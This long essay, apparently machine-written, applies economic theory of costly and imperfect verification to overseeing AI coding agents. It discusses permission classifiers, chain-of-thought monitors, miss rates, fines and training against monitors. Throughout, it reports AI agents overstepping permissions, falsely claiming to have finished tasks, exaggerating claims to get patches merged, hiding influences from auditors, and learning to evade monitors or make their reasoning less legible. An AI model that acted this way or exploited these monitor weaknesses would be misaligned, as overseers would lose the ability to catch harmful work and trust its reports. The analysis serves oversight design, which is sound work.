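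A block in auto mode works somewhat like the refusal in Kattwinkel and Knoepfle's rule. By default the action doesn't happen, and the agent can look for a safer route or ask the user for permission, which resembles an appeal. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user anyway. Unflagged actions go ahead as the agent wrote them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of these commands, a miss rate of 11%. The testers, who didn't know what the study was about, refused only 143. So the monitor did far better than the human review it replaced, though clearly dangerous commands should be among the easiest to catch.

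Anthropic also asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. This suggests that the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had studied. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

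An independent test of the same product produced the most striking difference. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which things the agent was allowed to touch lay next to similar things it wasn't. Of 142 actions that overstepped the agent's permission, 115 (81%) went ahead. The system also blocked 20% of the permitted actions. Some actions never reached the classifier because auto mode allows them automatically, but even among the 160 actions in the category it judges, the classifier missed 70% of those that overstepped permission.

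The 81% and Anthropic's 17% can both be right, because the stress test contains far more borderline cases than ordinary work does. But out of 20 harmful actions, a monitor would let 16 through at the 81% rate and three or four at the 17% rate. A company that wants to use the formula has to know which test its own work resembles.

### Reading the reasoning

Monitors do better when they can also read the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, reports the largest set of tests. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict a property of an agent's behavior, such as whether it cheated, from what the monitor can observe. The score depends on both the monitor and the agent, so a change in the score alone doesn't show which of them changed.

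The 13 evaluations cover 24 test environments and follow three designs. In some, the researchers change the task, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can detect the effect of the change. In others, the agent solves a mathematics or physics problem that has only a few known solutions, and the monitor must identify which one the agent used. In the rest, the outcome directly reveals misconduct. For example, an agent that passes the tests for an impossible programming task must have cheated.

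The score multiplies the share of cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and the one in the base-rate example would score 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.88. Unlike the share of flags that are right, the score doesn't change when misconduct becomes rarer, so it can fairly compare models that misbehave at different rates. But it treats missed cases and false alarms alike, so a monitor that caught 98% and raised false alarms on 10% would also score 0.88. In the batch of 10,000, that monitor would miss 0.4 harmful outputs on average instead of two, but the engineer would have to review about 1,000 flags instead of 218.

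The score can also overstate how well a monitor does in the tests with hints. In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, an agent picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the hinted answers, and a monitor that flags this share gets full marks. But the agent actually follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, so the hint caused 94% of these answers. A monitor could miss a quarter of them and still get full marks. The researchers chose this lenient standard because they usually can't tell which individual answers the hint caused.

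OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors with access to the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, even when the reasoning was all they saw. Longer reasoning generally made agents easier to monitor. The paper concludes that most leading reasoning models are fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and cautions that the results may not carry over to misconduct in real use. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues found that several leading models' reasoning was easy to follow and contained most of what a reader needed to reach the same answer. Their method measures how models reason by default, not how they would reason if they were trying to avoid detection.

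In the tests where outcomes reveal misconduct, the monitors' main weakness was false alarms. Guan and colleagues looked for genuine misses and found them in only one group of tasks, in which the agent's tools didn't work and it could pretend to have finished. This lie takes no planning, so it may leave no trace in the reasoning. False alarms may be less of a problem in practice, because a company would adjust the monitors to its ordinary traffic, which the researchers didn't do. For the same reason, nobody can use the two error rates from these tests to calculate how many flags an engineer would have to read.

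OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. It raised none at the highest level. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported. This is encouraging, but a miss rate would also have to count the cases that neither the employees nor the monitor noticed.

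The monitored model can also change. OpenAI once called it reassuring that models struggled to control their own reasoning (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable released model, controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. Astra's system card, as The Stack quotes it, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" across most output lengths. A miss rate measured on Sol may therefore be too low for Astra, even with the same monitor.

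OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. But fewer flags can mean less misconduct, more misses or both, so a count of flags can't establish that a model has become safer when it has also become harder to monitor. As an invented example, suppose the older model produced 20 harmful outputs and the monitor missed 10% of them, while the newer one produced 12 and the monitor missed 25%. Correct flags would fall from 18 to nine, but missed harmful outputs would rise from two to three. OpenAI does have other evidence that Astra respects limits better.

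## When checks miss things

A monitor's flag sends a patch to the engineer, who still has to find out what is wrong with it. The calculations so far assumed she always would. In practice, reviewers overlook bugs and broken code passes tests, and even a small share of misses removes the strict default's protection against lying.

### More checks, and a limit on what a claim can win

Erlanson and Kleiner replace the perfect check with one that works with probability p. The check reveals the agent's true type if it works and returns whatever type the agent claimed if it fails. A result that differs from the claim therefore proves that the agent lied, but a result that matches could mean either that the agent was honest or that the check failed. They also assume that checking the same agent again adds no information.

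Under perfect checks, a false claim of t succeeded with probability P(t) − Q(t), its total chance of success minus its chance of success after a check. Now a check stops a liar only with probability p, so the false claim succeeds with probability P(t) − pQ(t). Nobody gains by lying if this is no more than φ, the worst-off type's chance of success. Rearranged, the condition is

Q(t) ≥ (P(t) − φ) / p

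If a check catches a false claim with probability p, the overseer has to check each claim 1/p times as often as if checks were perfect. The best rule therefore replaces the cost of a check, c, with c/p. If the engineer catches 80% of false claims, her two-hour review counts as 2.5 hours.

But she can't check a claim more often than every time. Since Q(t) is at most P(t), the condition also implies

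P(t) ≤ φ / (1 − p)

So no claim, however strong and however true, may succeed more than 1/(1 − p) times as often as the weakest one.

| Share of lies a check exposes | Cost of a check is multiplied by | Strongest claim may succeed, compared with the weakest, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | no limit |
| 99% | 1.01 | 100 times as often |
| 95% | 1.05 | 20 times as often |
| 80% | 1.25 | 5 times as often |
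| 50% | 2 | 2 times as often |
| 20% | 5 | 1.25 times as often |

In the voting rule, the limit usually does no harm because a bare vote wins fairly often. If the executive's consultants expose 80% of false figures, the higher effective cost of checking raises the weight of a bare vote to about 3.5 million for sales and 2.0 million for production. A head of sales who would gain only a little, and just votes, gets the investment 69% of the time. A claim of 9 million gets it 91% of the time, which is about 1.3 times as often and far below the limit of five times.

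The executive does have to change which claims she checks. The claim of 9 million is decisive 23% of the time. If she checked it only then, a head of sales who falsely claimed 9 million would get his investment 73% of the time, compared with 69% if he voted honestly. To remove the temptation to lie, she has to check the claim 28% of the time, including some cases where a bare vote would have been enough.

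These extra checks work because they threaten the liar with a real loss. If his claim isn't decisive, being caught loses him an investment he would have won anyway, whereas a liar whose claim is decisive would have lost by being honest and so has nothing to lose. But the executive then has to commit not only to paying for the checks but also to turning down an investment she would otherwise have made, only because its supporter lied. Erlanson and Kleiner point out that she never has to turn down an investment for this reason when checks are perfect.

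The guarantee of honesty also becomes weaker. Honesty is still an agent's best choice on average, but not always once he knows what the others will claim. If the head of sales finds out that production will claim a loss of 6 million, he knows that a bare vote will lose, while a false claim of 9 million will win one time in five, even though the executive is certain to check it.

If checks miss enough lies, the limit on how often a claim can win takes effect. Suppose a bare vote wins half the time and a check exposes only 40% of lies. No claim may then win more than 83% of the time, so the executive has to cap the weight of very strong claims and treat all claims above the cap alike. Erlanson and Kleiner show that no cap is needed if gains and losses are symmetric and checks expose more than half of all lies, because a bare vote then wins at least half the time.

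### Why a strict default rewards lying

The selective rule for patches has no equivalent of a bare vote. If the strong model makes a weak claim, the team uses the weaker model's patch, so φ is zero. The limit φ/(1 − p) is then also zero, however close p is to 1, so the engineer can't accept any strong claim without giving the model a reason to lie.

A model with a harmful patch never gets it merged if it is honest. If it claims 8 hours, the engineer always reviews the patch, but with p = 0.8 she misses the problem one time in five and merges it. A model that cares only about merging will therefore claim 8 hours every time.

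The engineer must then review a patch for every bug. Of these patches, 47% pass, and one in seven of those is harmful. The team saves 2.1 hours per bug, compared with 4.0 under perfect checks and 3.0 if it never used the strong model. Most of the loss relative to perfect checks comes from the time she spends reviewing patches that an honest model would not have put forward, and about half an hour comes from the harmful patches she misses.

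In the two-agent example, the favored agent's worst-off types get the good 40% of the time, so even with p = 0.8 its strongest claims may always succeed. The limit is zero only for the other agent, which gets nothing when its claim is weak.

The engineer can remove the model's incentive to exaggerate by merging one in five of the patches with weak claims unread, which gives them the same chance that a lie would have. She still reviews every claim of 8. This saves the team 3.5 hours per bug, and Erlanson and Kleiner's conditions imply that no other rule that keeps the model honest does better in this example.

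This policy is strange because the engineer would merge a fifth of the patches that the model itself had reported as harmful. She can't make an exception for those, because a model with a harmful patch would then claim 8 again. The policy also doesn't reduce the number of harmful patches merged, which is about seven per 100 bugs whether the model lies or she rewards its honesty. It only saves her the useless reviews. The model in this theory faces no penalty beyond losing the merge, and a penalty for getting caught could allow a less awkward solution.

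Because checks can miss harmful patches, the engineer also has to consider how much harm one could do. With perfect checks, she could use the strong model however bad its worst patches were, because she would always catch them. With p = 0.8, she should stop using it if a harmful patch would set the team back more than 16 hours compared with the default. Adding a second reviewer whose mistakes were independent of hers would reduce the misses to 4%. But a good patch would then take four hours to review, so the limit on harm would rise only to 26 hours.

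### What "approximately optimal" means

Ben-Porath and colleagues say, without giving a proof, that if checks are nearly perfect, a rule that is approximately a favored-agent mechanism is approximately optimal. This claim seems to conflict with the limit of zero, which applies even if checks catch 99.9% of lies.

The table shows how both can be true. It gives the hours saved per bug under the selective rule when the model always claims 8, and under the modified rule, which merges a share 1 − p of the patches with weak claims. The last column gives the largest setback from a harmful patch at which the modified rule still beats never using the strong model. In the patch example, the setback is nine hours.

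| Share of lies a review exposes | Selective rule, model always claims 8 | Modified rule, model honest | Largest tolerable setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.7 | 4.0 | no limit |
| 99% | 2.6 | 4.0 | 301 hours |
| 95% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 61 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 | 3.7 | 31 hours |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.5 | 16 hours |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 7 hours |

The modified rule gets worse gradually as checks get worse. When reviews expose 99% of lies, the only difference from the selective rule is that the engineer merges one in a hundred weak patches unread, and the team loses almost nothing. This fits the claim that an approximate rule is approximately optimal.

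The exact rule behaves differently. When reviews are perfect, a model has no reason to claim 8 for a bad patch, and even a tiny reward for honesty is enough to stop it. If reviews miss one lie in a hundred, the model has a reason to make that claim, and if it does, the average falls at once from 4.0 to 2.6 hours. An overseer who uses the theorem's exact rule could therefore be badly wrong to assume that a 1% miss rate will do about 1% of damage.

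At the other extreme, a check may be pure noise. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that the overseer should then choose the agent with the highest average type. This is still a favored-agent mechanism, with a threshold that nobody can pass. They describe the cases in between as "more complex" and leave them unsolved.

Misses also affect the baseline rule and the flag rule, even though the strong model makes no claims under either. The next table compares the rules in the patch example, using the strict version of the baseline rule and the earlier monitor, which misses 10% of harmful patches.

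| Rule | Perfect reviews | Reviews that catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the default | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Baseline rule, strict version | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Flag rule | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Selective rule, model honest | 4.0 | 4.0, but the model gains by lying |
| Selective rule, model always claims 8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Modified rule, model honest | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The baseline rule requires a review for 73% of bugs, so it leaves little room for missed harmful patches. If the engineer catches fewer than 82% of harmful patches, the team would do better to use the weaker model for everything. The flag rule remains worthwhile until she catches fewer than about 60%, but only if the strong model doesn't learn to avoid the monitor.

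The strict version of the baseline rule also protects the team less than before. It still keeps the team from shipping the strong model's work unread. But a harmful patch that differs from the baseline goes to the engineer, and if she misses the harm, the team ships it.

### Things a check never covers

In Erlanson and Kleiner's model, the check is equally likely to miss any lie. A reviewer who reads a random half of the files in a patch roughly fits this model, because she has an even chance of finding a fault in any one file. Ben-Porath and colleagues give a similar example of a check that covers a random selection of an agent's documents.

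Other checks miss the same thing every time. A test may show that a patch fixes the bug but not whether anyone will be able to maintain the code. Ben-Porath and colleagues handle this case by splitting the agent's information into a part that a check can verify and a part that it can't. The overseer can't get the agent to report the second part honestly if the report affects its chances, so she may as well ignore it. She then treats the agent's type as its average value given the part she can verify, and the theorem applies as before.

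Suppose a patch that fixes the bug saves 10 hours if the code is easy to maintain and 6 if it isn't, and both are equally likely. If the engineer can verify only that the bug is gone, the patch counts as saving 8 hours. She will sometimes merge a patch that saves only 6, but her estimate is right on average, and the model still gains nothing by lying about whether the patch works.

So a blind spot can do less damage to honesty than an occasional miss, but this depends on the qualities the check can't detect staying the same. In the theorem, an agent's type is fixed before the overseer announces a rule. A model, however, produces the patch being checked, and if its training rewards only what the tests cover, it has no reason to write code that is easy to maintain. If the share of maintainable patches then falls from half to a tenth, the average passing patch is worth 6.4 hours, while the engineer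 still values it at 8.

### When the agent isn't sure either

The strong model may not know whether its patch works. A review then both verifies the model's claim and gives the engineer information the model didn't have. *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection* (Khalfan, 2023) studies this situation with a single agent. Despite the title, the inspection is exact and the agent's information is noisy. Khalfan mentions noisy inspections only as an extension that should lead to a similar rule.

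Suppose half of the strong model's patches come with high confidence. Of these, four in five save five hours more than the default, and the rest set the team back nine hours. The other half come with low confidence. One in 20 of those is good, and the rest set the team back nine hours. A review takes two hours and always shows whether a patch is good.

If the engineer could see the model's confidence, she would merge the confident patches unread and ignore the others, saving the team 4.1 hours per bug. But under that rule, a model that acts to get its patches merged would always express high confidence.

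Suppose she instead reviews only confident patches and never uses the others. A model with an uncertain patch has nothing to lose by expressing confidence, since its patch might be among the 5% that pass. She again has to review everything, and the average falls to 3.1 hours. Perfect inspection doesn't prevent this, because a model can exaggerate its confidence and still have a patch that passes.

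Under Khalfan's best rule for such cases, the overseer inspects every agent with a high signal and accepts it only if the inspection finds a high enough value. She never inspects agents with a low signal but still accepts them with a small probability, equal to the chance that an agent at the dividing line would pass an inspection. In the example, the engineer would merge 5% of the uncertain patches unread, and the team would save 3.8 hours per bug.

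The reasoning in Khalfan's model is the same as for imperfect checks. A weak agent that makes a strong claim has some chance of success, so the overseer has to give it about the same chance if it doesn't make one. But in Khalfan's model, an agent that passes after overstating its confidence really is good, whereas a lie that a faulty check misses may be harmful.

Khalfan compares the rule with what a fully informed overseer would do and finds four kinds of loss. An overseer following the rule accepts some agents with low signals that she would reject if she were fully informed. She inspects some slightly better agents that full information would lead her to reject outright, and some very good ones that it would lead her to accept outright. She also rejects agents that inspection has shown to be slightly better than nothing. This high bar after inspection makes it harder for weak agents to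 pass by luck, so she doesn't have to accept as many of them uninspected.

That last loss is hard to commit to. An engineer who has spent two hours checking a patch and found it slightly better than the default will want to merge it. If she always merges such patches, uncertain patches are more likely to pass, and to keep the model's claims honest she has to merge more of the patches with weak claims without reading them. Khalfan shows that the overseer does worse overall when she can't commit to the higher bar, and worse still when she can't commit to her inspections either.

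Inspecting everyone, accepting everyone without inspection or rejecting everyone can be better than the selective rule, depending on the cost of inspection and how much the agent knows. An agent's claims are useful to the overseer only if the agent can tell its good work from its bad work.

### How accurate real checks are

The models above include only false acceptances, where bad work passes. Real checks also produce false rejections, where good work fails, and the two errors have different effects.

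False rejections give a model with a bad patch no reason to exaggerate. If the engineer catches every harmful patch but also rejects 30% of the patches worth 8, the selective rule still saves 3.5 hours per bug. But if she also misses 20% of harmful patches, the modified rule saves just under 3 hours, so the strong model is no longer worth using.

Making a test stricter often reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and loosening it does the opposite. In the patch example, under the modified rule, one percentage point of false acceptance does as much damage as 1.6 points of false rejection. If a harmful patch set the team back 100 hours instead of nine, one point of false acceptance would do as much damage as about 20 points of false rejection.

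OpenAI found false rejections when it audited SWE-bench Verified in 2026. In this benchmark, AI models try to fix real software problems, and a solution counts as correct if it passes a set of tests. Of the 138 problems audited, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

OpenAI audited problems that models often failed to solve, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. Tests that reject correct solutions are a likely reason for repeated failure, so the 59.4% figure is not the error rate of software tests in general. At least 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark, were faulty. The 59.4% is also a share of problems rather than solutions, since a faulty test may reject only some of the correct solutions.

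The selection makes the audit a poor guide to false acceptance. A test that accepts bad work makes models appear to succeed, so problems with such tests would mostly be among those OpenAI left out. For an overseer worried about harmful patches, false acceptances matter more than false rejections.

OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, are broken. An overseer can't put a total like this into the formulas, because she needs to know separately how often the tests pass bad work and how often they fail good work, for the kind of work she is reviewing.

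Human reviewers can be very poor checks. In Anthropic's permission study, testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, which gives a p of about 0.14. At that p, a weak claim would have to succeed at least 86% as often as the strongest one to keep an agent honest, and a two-hour review would count as almost 15 hours, more than any patch in the example is worth. The testers were approving requests in the middle of other work, so an engineer who sits down to read a patch should do better. But the approvals without comment that He and colleagues found at their software firm may be more like the testers' approvals than a careful review.

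Anthropic's classifier did much better on the same commands, with a p of 0.89. The published rates for auto mode's two stages imply that the second stage wrongly cleared about 11% of the real oversteps that reached it and wrongly upheld about 5% of the false alarms. The 11% figure is based on only a few dozen cases.

A model used as a reviewer may also have a different p for different mistakes. If it accepts wrong answers it would also have given, as the judges in Kim and colleagues' study did, it could catch nearly all the errors in a test set written by people and far fewer of those made by a similar model.

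The engineer can't learn p from her ordinary reviews, because if everything passes, the model may be honest or she may be missing its lies. To estimate p, she needs patches with known faults, and to estimate false rejections, she needs patches known to be good. The samples also have to be large. If she catches all of 50 planted faults, her true miss rate could still be as high as 6%. In the patch example, that rate would limit the setback she can tolerate to about 50 hours, whereas if she missed nothing she could tolerate a setback of any size.

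## Whether a trained model responds to the prospect of a check

Under the selective rule, a review can expose a harmful patch, and the prospect of a review can deter the strong model from claiming 8 hours for such a patch. The theorem relies on deterrence. It assumes an agent that knows the rule, wants its patch merged and foresees what a check would find. A trained language model may not meet these assumptions.

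### What a fine would add

So far, the only penalty for lying has been losing the good. Ben-Porath and colleagues also consider an overseer who can impose a fine, F, where getting the good is worth 1. She can then skip some checks without making lying attractive. The best rule is still a favored-agent mechanism, but she checks a claim that passes the threshold only with probability 1/(1 + F). This lowers the average cost of verifying a claim to c/(1 + F), so she also sets a lower threshold.

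The table applies this to the earlier example with two agents and a checking cost of 0.08.

| Fine | Lowest type that can displace agent 1 | Chance of a check once a claim passes | Share of all cases with a check | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 100% | 60% | 0.608 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 50% | 36% | 0.634 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 25% | 20% | 0.649 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 10% | 9% | 0.659 |

With a fine of 9, the overseer checks fewer than one case in ten and earns almost as much as she would if she knew both types without checking (0.667).

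These figures assume that the good is worth the same to every type. Otherwise, agents that want it more would be more willing to risk the fine. Ben-Porath and colleagues also find that an agent is more likely to become the favored agent if its penalty for getting caught is small. Suppose the overseer can impose a fine of 1 on agent 2 and none on agent 1. Agent 1's threshold is then 0.32 and agent 2's is 0.24, so by default she should accept agent 1 without checking it. An AI model unaffected by penalties would have the same advantage.

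Fines also help when checks miss things. A false claim that always leads to a check succeeds with probability 1 − p and otherwise costs the liar F. It stops paying once

F ≥ (1 − p) / p

The necessary fine is 0.25 if checks expose 80% of lies and 1 if they expose half. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives a similar condition for AI agents that have to justify their proposals to an auditor. That condition also includes the effort of writing each report, so a smaller fine is enough if a convincing lie takes more work than the truth.

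In the patch example, if reviews catch 80% of harmful patches, a fine of 0.25 lets the engineer keep the model honest without merging weak patches unread. This raises the team's saving from 3.5 to 4.0 hours per bug.

But a fine can also be too large. If reviews wrongly reject a share r of good patches, an honest claim of 8 succeeds with probability 1 − r, and otherwise the model is fined F. Once F exceeds (1 − r)/r, the model does better by understating the quality of its good patches. With r = 0.3, that threshold is about 2.3. A workable fine exists whenever reviews reject bad patches more often than good ones, but the range of workable fines may be narrow.

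A rule that relies on fines also lets through more harmful patches if the model ignores them. With a fine of 1 and reviews that catch 80% of harmful patches, the engineer needs to review only 62.5% of the claims of 8. The team then saves 4.25 hours per bug if the model is honest, and 2.1 hours if it claims 8 every time regardless of the fine. In the second case, reviewing every claim would save about as many hours, but the team would merge a fifth of all harmful patches instead of half.

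### Penalties that take back only part of the prize

In many organizations, the worst penalty for lying is losing something the liar has already enjoyed for a while. An employer can fire someone who lied on an application, but that person keeps the salary they have earned. Similarly, a team can revert a harmful patch a month after merging it, but the patch was still in the codebase for that month.

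*Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li, 2017) assumes that inspection is costly and that the overseer can take back only a share s of what a liar gained. This limited punishment restricts how often the strongest claim may win, just as a check that exposes only a share s of lies would.

How much this matters depends on the number of agents. Suppose s is 0.8, so the strongest claim may win at most five times as often as the weakest, and the overseer picks an agent at random whenever all claims are weak. With two of our agents, the weakest claim wins 22% of the time, so the strongest can win every time. With three, the weakest claim wins only 7% of the time, because another agent is more likely to have a strong claim. The overseer then has to treat all claims above some cap alike, so that the strongest wins less often.

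Li finds that a single threshold is best when there are few agents, while a larger number requires a threshold and a cap. With enough agents, the threshold and the cap are equal. The overseer then shortlists every agent above that value and some of those below it, picks a winner at random from the shortlist, and inspects the winner only if it claimed to be above that value.

Limited penalties also restrict how much she can favor one agent. With two agents and s = 0.8, she can give the good to agent 1 in at most 55% of the cases where both claims are weak. If she always chose agent 1, as in the original rule, agent 2's weakest types would have nothing to lose by lying.

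Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, show that free checks don't solve this problem. In their model, the overseer always learns the winner's true type afterwards and can then destroy part of the prize. If she gives the prize to the agent with the highest claim, an agent with a low type has almost no chance if it is honest, so it exaggerates despite the penalty. Agents with medium types then have to exaggerate to keep up, and eventually everyone makes the highest possible claim, which leaves the overseer no better off than if she had chosen at random.

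Their solution for a few agents is to set a lowest and a highest permitted claim and choose the highest claim within that range. For many agents, the solution is again a shortlist. Beyond a certain number, additional agents don't help the overseer. An engineer who collects 20 patches for each bug and merges the one with the strongest claim would face the same problem, if the models that wrote them respond to incentives as the theory assumes.

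### Foresight, training and selection

Checks can influence a model in at least three ways. One is foresight, the mechanism in the theorem. While writing a patch, the model may work out that a false claim would lead to a review that would expose it. If this works, the model's claims could change the same day the engineer announces a new rule.

Checks can also affect a model through training. A developer can reward outputs that pass a check and penalize those that fail, which makes the model produce more outputs that pass. This works even if the model doesn't know that anyone checks its work. Because the effect comes from past checks, a newly announced rule makes no difference until the next round of training.

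Developers can also select between finished models by withdrawing or retraining those that fail too many checks. Suppose two versions of a model look equally promising, but one writes harmful patches 1% of the time and the other 5%. If the developer checks 60 patches from each and keeps a version only if it finds nothing wrong, it will keep the better version 55% of the time and the worse one 5%. Selection can work even on a model with no foresight, but it favors whatever passes the checks, so a version that wrote harmful patches only outside of tests would always survive.

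*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) discusses what could replace fines for AI systems. While a program is still learning, a developer can reduce its reward as a penalty. The paper describes simple pricing programs that learned to collude to keep prices high. Penalizing any price above the market average sharply reduced this collusion, and high penalties nearly eliminated it.

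An overseer of agents built on language models can, for example, reject an output, make the agent redo it under stricter limits, lower the agent's score, which reduces its chance of getting valuable work, or restrict its access to other agents. Rejecting an output only takes away the good being allocated, so economists wouldn't call it a fine. The other measures could deter a model that cares about its future work, but they may do nothing to deter one that treats each task separately. They can still protect the overseer by keeping an unreliable model away from important tasks.

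### What training on checked outputs teaches

Training can produce the same behavior as deterrence, even in a model with no foresight. Suppose the developer gives the strong model a reward of 1 for each merged patch, whether or not the engineer reviewed it. If patches with a claim of 4 are merged unread, a model that sometimes claims 4 for harmful patches will be rewarded, and training will make such claims more common. Under the selective rule with perfect reviews, no false claim earns a reward, so training doesn't encourage exaggeration. The theorem's conditions are therefore useful even for a model that doesn't reason about checks, provided the same rule applies during training.

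This no longer works if the developer trains only on the outputs someone checked. Suppose the strong model writes 100 harmful patches, and the monitor flags 90 and misses 10. The engineer rejects the 90, and the developer trains the model to avoid patches like them. The other 10 never enter the training data, so training doesn't directly discourage them. The model may generalize and stop writing those too. But if it stops writing only the kind the monitor recognizes, the same 10 harmful patches are still accepted, and the monitor's miss rate has risen from 10% to 100%.

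If the developer instead counts every merged patch as a success, the 10 missed patches earn the same reward as good ones, so training encourages them.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests how the frequency of audits and the size of fines affect training. The expected fine was 1 in every condition, so a model audited 2% of the time faced a fine of 50, and one audited 20% of the time faced a fine of 5. Frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large ones, although the two would deter equally if only the expected fine mattered. For each tenfold increase in the audit rate, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's about 4 percentage points more often.

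The likely reason is that, in training, a rare but enormous fine makes a few examples dominate the update to the model, so it learns less from the others. An agent that calculated its expected fine in advance wouldn't have this problem.

The same study tried aiming audits at suspicious answers. This achieved a win rate of 73.1%, compared with 71.4% for auditing 20% of answers at random, and the random audits needed 2.4 times as many calls to the trusted scorer. The paper found no large-scale avoidance, in which the model would learn to stay just below the level of suspicion that triggers an audit, and the audit rate rose during training. This is encouraging for flag rules, but the runs lasted only 600 training steps, and a longer run might give the model more opportunity to learn what the trigger misses.

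Training against a monitor has gone wrong in other cases. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies theories of crime and deterrence to AI incidents, compares the models in these cases to offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend. It cites OpenAI's finding about hidden intent and Anthropic's report that exposing a model's reasoning to grading pressure "substantially damaged" monitorability in one line of models. The paper concludes that a penalized model may learn evasion unless developers keep the signal they penalize separate from the one they monitor. For the engineer, this would mean keeping at least one monitor's verdicts out of the training data.

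### Models that know the rule

To test a model's foresight, researchers need to tell it about a rule and see whether its behavior changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, come closest to a direct test of audit rules. They ask a model to answer a question and rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of the question influenced its answer. For example, a model might choose between two job candidates and rate how much one candidate's lateness mattered. The verifier then changes that detail three times and counts how often the choice changes.

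The model loses points equal to the squared difference between its report and the measured influence. Three trials measure that influence only roughly, so even an honest report loses points. If a detail changes the answer half the time, an honest report of 0.5 loses 0.083 points on average when the verifier checks it. If the verifier mostly checks details that the model reports as important, the model can avoid the loss by reporting zero.

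Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do. It reported zero for 37% of the details when high reports were more likely to be checked, and was always truthful when the chance of a check didn't depend on the report. When a tenth of the checks were independent of the report, it was truthful about 98% of the time.

They then gave the choice to five models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, including Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers listed the possible reports and the expected score for each, the models nearly always chose the report with the highest score, hiding influences under one audit rule and telling the truth under the other. When the models saw only a description of the rule, the rule affected their choices much less, and they chose the truthful report much less often.

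The first result shows that these models can follow an incentive when someone has already done the calculation. It is little evidence that they can foresee a check, because they only had to pick the largest number from a list. The second result is closer to the situation in the theorem, and there the models responded only weakly. When the models played repeated rounds and saw their scores, their reports moved in the predicted direction, most clearly for the two strongest models. So a model that doesn't work out an incentive from a description may still learn it from feedback within one conversation.

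In the experiment, unlike in the theorem, a strong report earns no reward. Under the selective rule, an honest claim of 8 also triggers a review, but it leads to a merge. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that even if a check does an honest agent some harm, the best rule stays the same as long as the good is worth more to the agent than avoiding that harm. If a developer penalized failed reviews but didn't reward merges, the strong model would be in the same position as Zhang and colleagues' models and could avoid all penalties by never making a strong claim.

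*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tests a different rule that rewards honesty. In its auction, three models submit secret bids for one item, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder can't do better than bidding what the item is worth to it, because its bid affects only whether it wins.

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two older models from Meta. The bidder with the highest value won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, that bidder always bid its true value of 90, but with Llama 3.1 8B it did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. They conclude that a rule's guarantee of honesty doesn't automatically carry over to language models, and that someone who looked only at who won would have missed the difference.

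However, the inaccurate bids may not have cost anything. If the next-highest bidder bid its true value of 65, any bid between 75 and 100 would have won at the same price. The smaller model may have misinterpreted the rule, or it may have bid imprecisely because precision didn't matter. Weak agents under the favored-agent mechanism also lose nothing by being inaccurate, so the engineer can't assume that every claim is an accurate estimate just because nobody gains by lying.

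*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) examines whether a model responds to the promise of a reward. Some prompts told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success, while others were neutral. The 60 tasks had answers that a program could check, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Each task was run with every combination of the two kinds of prompt and two ways of allocating computing resources, for a total of 240 runs.

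With the ordinary allocation, the model solved 90% of the tasks under the neutral prompt and 87% under the prompt that promised a bonus, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). It falsely claimed success in none of the 60 neutral runs and one of the 60 bonus runs. Su concludes that words don't act as an incentive unless they change what the model can do or receive.

This experiment's 240 runs provide limited evidence because three of the four kinds of task were so easy that the models always solved them. Only the 15 scheduling tasks left room for improvement, and the model solved nine of them under the neutral prompt and eight under the prompt that promised a reward. That prompt didn't describe a check or a penalty for lying, so a model that ignored its empty promise might still respond to a rule that had consequences.

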